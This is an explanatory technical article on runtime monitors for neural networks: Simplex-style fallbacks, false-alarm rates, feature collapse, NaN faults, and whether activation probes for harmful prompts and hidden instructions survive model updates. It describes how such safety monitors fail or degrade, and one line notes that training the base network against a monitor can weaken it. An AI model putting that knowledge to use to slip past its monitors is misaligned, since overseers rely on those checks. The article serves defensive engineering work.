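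A joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, should fill part of the gap. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the end of December 2026. Another aviation standard, ASTM F3269, deals less with how a network learned than with how to limit a complex function using monitors and a backup, an approach known as run-time assurance.

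### Handing control to a simpler system

The idea behind run-time assurance goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which SoS-VO (2024) lists among the roots of runtime monitoring. Simplex pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

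The last condition is the difficult one. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If half a second passes between the first sign of trouble and the start of braking, the car travels another 10 metres, for a total of 50. A correct alarm that comes when an obstacle is 45 metres away may therefore be too late to prevent a collision.

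As Ferreira and colleagues describe, Phan and colleagues adapted the design to neural networks that control a machine. A simple backup controller is harder to find for networks that interpret camera images. A factory robot can use a laser to compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, without knowing what the obstacle is. A car can't do this so easily, because a laser alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every detected object would hardly be usable. Recognising the object usually takes a neural network, which is the kind of component the backup was meant to avoid.

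Many systems therefore hand control to the driver or brake. Ferreira and colleagues also describe milder reactions, such as switching to a spare sensor, examining part of the scene with a higher-resolution sensor, or replacing an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". These reactions improve safety less when the alarm is correct, but they make false alarms much less harmful.

The backup needs monitoring too. Pike and colleagues describe an incident in August 2005, when a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched and changed speed violently after taking off from Perth. One of its accelerometers had failed earlier, and the fault-tolerance software had switched to another. When the second one also failed, the software switched back to the first, which was still broken. The software's designers had assumed that the two would not be broken at the same time, and nobody had repaired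 the first because the software had not reported its failure.

### What false alarms cost

Reading activations does not disrupt a journey, but acting on the monitor's output can. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. SelfChecker++ averaged a false positive rate of 1.9% outside its hardest test, which would mean nearly 700 false alarms an hour.

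Under Copilot's functionality constraint, a monitor may change a program's behaviour only if the program has violated its specification. A Copilot monitor checks an exact rule, so an alarm is good evidence of a violation. A monitor that reads activations produces only a statistical estimate, and it violates the constraint whenever it brakes the car although the network's answer was correct.

Whether an alarm justifies action depends on how often alarms are right. Suppose the network is wrong on one picture in 1,000, or 36 an hour, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors. Each hour it then raises about 32 correct alarms and 360 false ones. Braking at every alarm is worthwhile only if an undetected error does, on average, more than 11 times as much harm as unnecessary braking. The average harm may not be that high, because many errors have no consequences. Ferreira and colleagues give the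 example of a tree that the network labels as a street lamp.

False alarms tend to come in runs because successive pictures are nearly identical, which limits the benefit of waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But if a false alarm on one picture made another on the next 90% likely, the 360 false alarms an hour would form about 36 runs, of which 29 would reach three. Waiting for three would then remove only a fifth of the interruptions. It would also delay every correct alarm by 0.2 seconds, or another 4 metres at 20 metres a second.

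A stricter threshold helps only if there are enough data to set it. In their monitor for street scenes, Hashemi and colleagues compared each new picture with 100 normal ones. The strictest setting flags a picture only if its score is higher than all 100. A normal picture will do this by chance about once in 101 times, which still gives around 356 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one in ten hours would require about 360,000 independent normal pictures, not successive frames from a few drives.

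It may be more productive to ask when an error would matter. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Dreossi and colleagues found that mistakes in detecting obstacles endangered a simulated car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A monitor that can brake only in those situations will interrupt far fewer journeys. Engineers can check this by running the same simulated drives with and without the monitor, as Stocco and colleagues did, and counting the accidents it prevents and the journeys it disrupts. These tests are necessary even if the base network is unchanged.

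### Retraining as the alternative

The case for non-interference depends on the frozen network being worth preserving. The opposing view is that a network trained to give warnings will give better ones. Training the network on the answer and the warning together can shape its layers to keep information that is useful for the warning. A monitor on a frozen network can use only the information the layers already retain.

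Several designs follow this approach. SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, learns to classify and to decline at the same time. Hashemi and colleagues mention two methods for object detectors that train a separate uncertainty branch, one of which retrains the detector from scratch. They object that such methods defeat the purpose of monitoring a given network because they can't be applied once it is finished and frozen. The objection is fair if the network already exists, but it isn't evidence that a monitor on a frozen network detects more.

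Few studies directly compare joint training with training a monitor on a frozen network. Ferreira and colleagues base their case for joint training on the design, not on a test of both approaches with the same network and data. The closest comparison comes from the biological weapons experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a retrained copy of the last layer did better than the best simple probe. The copy was also far larger than the probe, so its advantage may come partly from size. Because the original layer stayed in place, the experiment also suggests a compromise in which an engineer retrains a copy of the last few layers and leaves the network that produces the answers unchanged.

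If that isn't enough, the engineer has to weigh the gain from retraining against the loss of evidence. If a network has an error rate e and its monitor catches a share r of the errors, the rate of undetected errors is e(1 − r). For example, if a frozen network is wrong on 1% of pictures and its monitor catches 60% of those errors, 0.40% of pictures have undetected errors. A retrained network whose monitor catches 75% of errors would lower this to 0.25% if it is still wrong on only 1% of pictures. If retraining raises the error rate to 1.6%, the rate of undetected errors is 0.40% again. The comparison also means little unless both versions raise equally many false alarms.

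A test of moderate size can show whether the retrained system makes fewer undetected errors than the frozen one. On 20,000 independent pictures, the expected counts are 80 for the frozen system and 50 for the retrained one, and the difference of 30 is more than twice its standard error of about 11. On 2,000 pictures, the expected counts would be 8 and 5, and chance could easily reverse their order. But a better average doesn't rule out new mistakes in rare and dangerous situations that the old network handled correctly, and tests of those situations cost the most to repeat.

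Retraining the network is easiest to justify before the first round of certification, when the manufacturer has to run the tests anyway, or when a new version is already due for other reasons. Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers normally develop learned components through repeated improvement. Between versions, retraining has to bring a large gain in handling a serious hazard, for example if the monitor on the frozen network misses most of the errors that cause collisions and tapping other layers doesn't help.

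Even then, the manufacturer can keep the old, tested network driving while the retrained one runs beside it on separate hardware, with the same camera pictures but no control over the car. Engineers can compare the two on real roads for months before making the switch. This needs nearly twice the computation, and it can't show how the car would behave if it followed the new network's answers, but it lets engineers see how those answers hold up on real roads before anyone depends on them.

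## What the monitor inherits from the network it reads

A monitor that doesn't change the base network can still fail because of it. The monitor gets all its information about the input from z, so it loses whatever the layers before the tap discard and inherits any errors they make.

### Different inputs, same activations

In the small network from earlier, the input (−1, −2) gives the hidden neurons sums of −1, −1 and −1.5. ReLU replaces all three with zero, so z = (0, 0, 0). The input (−2, −3) gives sums of −2, −1 and −2.5, so z is the same. The example monitor scores both inputs −0.5, which is its bias. Any other monitor on that layer, however large, would also give both inputs the same score.

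The same happens for every input with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, which is an eighth of the plane. If (−1, −2) is harmless and (−2, −3) is dangerous, the monitor must either miss the dangerous input or raise a false alarm on the harmless one. A monitor that reads x could separate the two inputs with a threshold on x₂.

Different prompts seem to produce different activations at a language model's last token, as *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues. But the difference can be too small for a monitor to use. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) therefore also counts near collisions, which are pairs of prompts whose activations lie within a small distance of each other.

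Unfamiliar inputs to an image network can produce activations similar to those of familiar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had not required the features that distinguish the two. A monitor that measured the distance to each class's usual activations had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

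Li and colleagues also tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear detector on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real monitor wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this detector couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which goes a little too far because their detector was linear and read late activations. A non-linear detector, or one that read an earlier layer, might find a difference that theirs missed.

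Information that does survive can still be hard to use. Keeping only the directions in z that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the distance-based monitor by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

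A narrow training set makes the problem worse. If every training picture is an X-ray, the fact that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help the network tell one disease from another, so training doesn't favor keeping that information. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network loses this information completely if it keeps only what is needed to predict its labels.

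Real networks keep some of the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. When Yang and colleagues used handwritten digits to test detection on networks trained on medical images, the error rate at a standard setting was 53%, compared with 95% for guessing and 0% for perfect detection, though a person would immediately tell the digits from medical images.

Researchers call this overlap "feature collapse." *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows an example in which constraining the feature space during training prevents it, but the owner of a frozen network would have to retrain the network to apply those constraints. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) treats feature collapse as a problem for run-time error detection.

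The box monitor of Wu and colleagues lets an engineer check a layer before deployment. If the boxes for right and wrong answers overlap, the engineer can make them smaller. If they still overlap, the network probably doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well at that layer, and the engineer should try another layer. The check covers only the errors in the engineer's data.

### Faults that reach the monitor

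A fault before the tap can corrupt both the answer and the warning. For the input (1, 2), the small network's activations were (1, 1, 1.5) and its answer was 3. The monitor's sigmoid value was 0.62, above the alarm threshold of 0.6. If a fault sets the first activation to 0, the answer drops to 2 and the sigmoid value to 0.18, so the answer is wrong and no alarm is raised. If a fault sets the third activation to 0 instead, the answer drops to 0 but the sigmoid value stays at 0.62, because the monitor gives that activation no weight. A fault after the tap changes only the answer, so the monitor cannot detect it.

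*Same Probe, Different Numbers* documents a case of corrupted activations. The 16-bit format float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and some activations in the language model Gemma-3-4B exceed that. When the researcher ran the model in this format, all the activations recorded from the middle of the network onwards became NaN ("not a number", a marker for an invalid result), and so did the output scores. The activations recorded at an early layer were finite, so a monitor reading that layer would have received ordinary-looking numbers even though the network's output was useless.

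"Greater than" and "less than" comparisons with NaN are always false. A program that raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold will therefore raise no alarm when the score is NaN, and a box monitor that checks for values below the minimum or above the maximum will miss a NaN value. The engineer can avoid this by making the monitor accept an input only if its score is at or below the threshold.

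Missing activations can also look like a safe result. If the base network stalls, a monitor that runs only when new activations arrive will never run, so it will raise no alarm, just as if it had found no problem. A monitor that reads a fixed place in memory may score the previous picture repeatedly. If nothing has been written there yet, it may read zeros, which in the small network are also the correct activations for an eighth of all inputs. If both programs share a processor, one crash or overload can stop them both.

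The monitor therefore needs a third result besides "alarm" and "no alarm", namely "no valid score". Before scoring, it should check that the activations:

- belong to the current picture or request
- arrived before the deadline
- have the expected length
- contain no NaN or infinite values

If the monitor returns nothing, a timer on separate hardware should report "no valid score", which the surrounding system must never treat as "no alarm".

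A system doesn't have to treat a missing monitor score as an emergency. If a car's camera takes 10 pictures a second and one set of activations in 10,000 arrives late, the car will lack a score three or four times an hour. Emergency braking each time would probably do more harm than the missing scores. The car could tolerate one missing score, slow down after two in a row and switch to its fallback after three. At 20 metres a second, it would have travelled about 6 metres between the last valid score and the switch. A chat service can pause the reply or send the conversation to a classifier that reads the text.

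### A monitor that reads the raw input

A monitor that reads x avoids many of these problems. It can work while the base network is stalled, and it can use information that the network's layers discard. Ferreira and colleagues weigh this independence and the easier engineering it brings against the lack of direct evidence about the network's errors. They consider input monitors effective when the manufacturer has clearly defined the operating conditions and the network is reliable within them. Otherwise, they favour a monitor tailored to the network.

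One common input monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. Researchers have used this in a simulator to predict when changes in the weather would make a self-driving car misbehave. But an autoencoder, too, may fail on different pictures than the base network does.

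A compromise is to train an input monitor on the base network's recorded failures, such as situations where a self-driving system handed back control. The monitor learns about that network's errors without needing its activations at run time, though Ferreira and colleagues suspect that access to them would improve it. Because its labels come from one version of the network, it is also less independent of later changes to the network.

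Yang and colleagues compared an image network fine-tuned on a narrow domain with a separate, general-purpose network that they did not fine-tune. On pictures from a different domain, the error rate was 38.9% with the fine-tuned network's features and 0.9% with the general network's. On unfamiliar classes from the same domain, it was 61.8% with the fine-tuned network's features and 79.7% with the general network's. The general network's features easily separated pictures from different domains but did not capture the fine distinctions between classes within the narrow domain.

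For language models, the advantage of reading activations depends on the test. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes on four models with simple classifiers that used only the prompt's text. In one collection, harmless prompts use the same alarming words as harmful ones, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on this collection, and the best text classifier had 0.73. On a second collection, which was not used to train the probes or the text classifier, the probes had 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier had 0.64.

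Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that probes sometimes did better than text classifiers and sometimes worse. On a benchmark of harmful requests, their probes scored 0.95 and two small text classifiers scored 0.76. On long documents with hidden instructions for the model, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.76 and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.84. Both papers used weak text classifiers, so their results provide little evidence of how a large one would compare.

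### Combining the two

The two kinds of monitor have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Yang and colleagues first check each picture with the general network. Only if the picture seems to come from the right domain do they pass it to a detector that uses the task network's own features. They set the first check to accept 99% of the training pictures, so it should add about one false alarm per 100 familiar pictures. Kramár and colleagues' cascade for Gemini similarly pairs a probe with a classifier that reads the text.

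It is tempting to estimate the benefit by multiplying the miss rates. If each monitor misses 20% of errors, the two together would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. This is valid only if their misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

and the last factor can be much higher than B's overall miss rate. Suppose 20% of the network's errors happen in fog, where both monitors do badly:

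| Where the error happens | Share of errors | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Fog | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| Overall | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Together they miss 13% of errors, more than three times the estimate of 4%. The monitors in this example share no software, and their misses are independent within each kind of weather, so only the fog makes them fail together. A dirty camera or a shared gap in training data would have the same effect. Monitors that read the same network may be especially prone to failing together. For instance, the four observer networks described earlier often missed the same attacks.

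The engineer should therefore run both monitors on the same recorded errors and count how many they both miss. With 200 errors, the expected count in this example is 8 if the misses are independent and 26 if they follow the table, which is a large enough difference to notice. The engineer should also count false alarms for the pair, because if either monitor can trigger a reaction and each flags 2% of harmless inputs, together they may flag up to 4%.

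### When the base network changes

A monitor's weights fit the activations of one version of the base network, but small numerical changes usually do little harm. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* varied the batch size and number format of three language models, leaving out the case that produced NaN. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When they read the model's reply, 12.9% changed where the model had written different words, but only 0.12% to 0.15% changed where the words stayed the same, so the probes were mostly reacting to different text.

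Changes to the weights can matter much more. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four safety tasks on two language models, froze the probes and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. Some updates compressed the model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model.

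| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The loss in AUROC depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe. A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a larger practical loss. The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

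Tsatsos's results look more reassuring. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's answers. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the first collection of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on the second. Yet the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

A simple model explains why a rotation of that size does little damage. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the activations spread equally in all directions, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30° this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models kept more than predicted, between 88% and 98%.

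The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probes used XSTest, which was also Tsatsos's first collection. Tsatsos chose the layers by their performance, while Duan included probes at six fixed depths. The tokens that a probe reads may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests probes for the authorship of a text. Further training had little effect on probes that read the text itself, but probes at the position where the model forms its answer carried over only partly. So a good result for one task, layer and token position is weak evidence that a probe will work for another.

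Even a probe that still ranks prompts well may need a new threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. AUROC doesn't measure these false positive rates at a fixed threshold, only how well the probe ranks prompts.

Most of the damage from fine-tuning seems repairable. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels and leaves the probe unchanged. It runs prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test, though by a lenient criterion: a probe had to regain only half its loss or rise above 0.70. The probes for personal data returned almost exactly to their original level. Duan recommends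 testing monitors again after any fine-tuning, and at least spot-checking them after compression.

Replacing the base network with an unrelated one is a bigger change, and it may cause no error message. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and width, so a probe for one will run on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried this, and the probes performed no better than chance. They instead describe each input by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred fixed examples, so that a probe receives comparable numbers from any model. On average, these probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on a new model. But one that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained directly on that model scored about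 0.79.

Alpman and Altun instead use 600 unlabelled sentences to fit a rotation between the activations of two models. For properties of the prompt, such as harmfulness, their best probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC. For a model's tendency to change its answer to agree with the user, one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the two models did this on different prompts and so the correct labels also differed. When the original labelled data are still available, Alpman and Altun usually prefer to train a new probe.

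Kramár et al. and Wong et al. report that deliberate pressure on a monitor, or training the base network against it, can also weaken the monitor.

To catch unannounced changes, the engineer can store a checksum of the network's weights with the monitor, along with a few reference inputs and their activations. Each time it starts, the software compares these with the running network and reports "no valid score" if either the checksum or the activations don't match. The checksum catches even small updates, which the reference activations might miss. Tsatsos found that some further-trained models had activations almost identical to the original's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. That corresponds to a difference of at most about 2%, not far above the roughly 1% that a change of batch size can cause in a common 16-bit format. The reference inputs catch problems that leave the weight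 file unchanged, such as a server loading Gemma-3-4B in float16.
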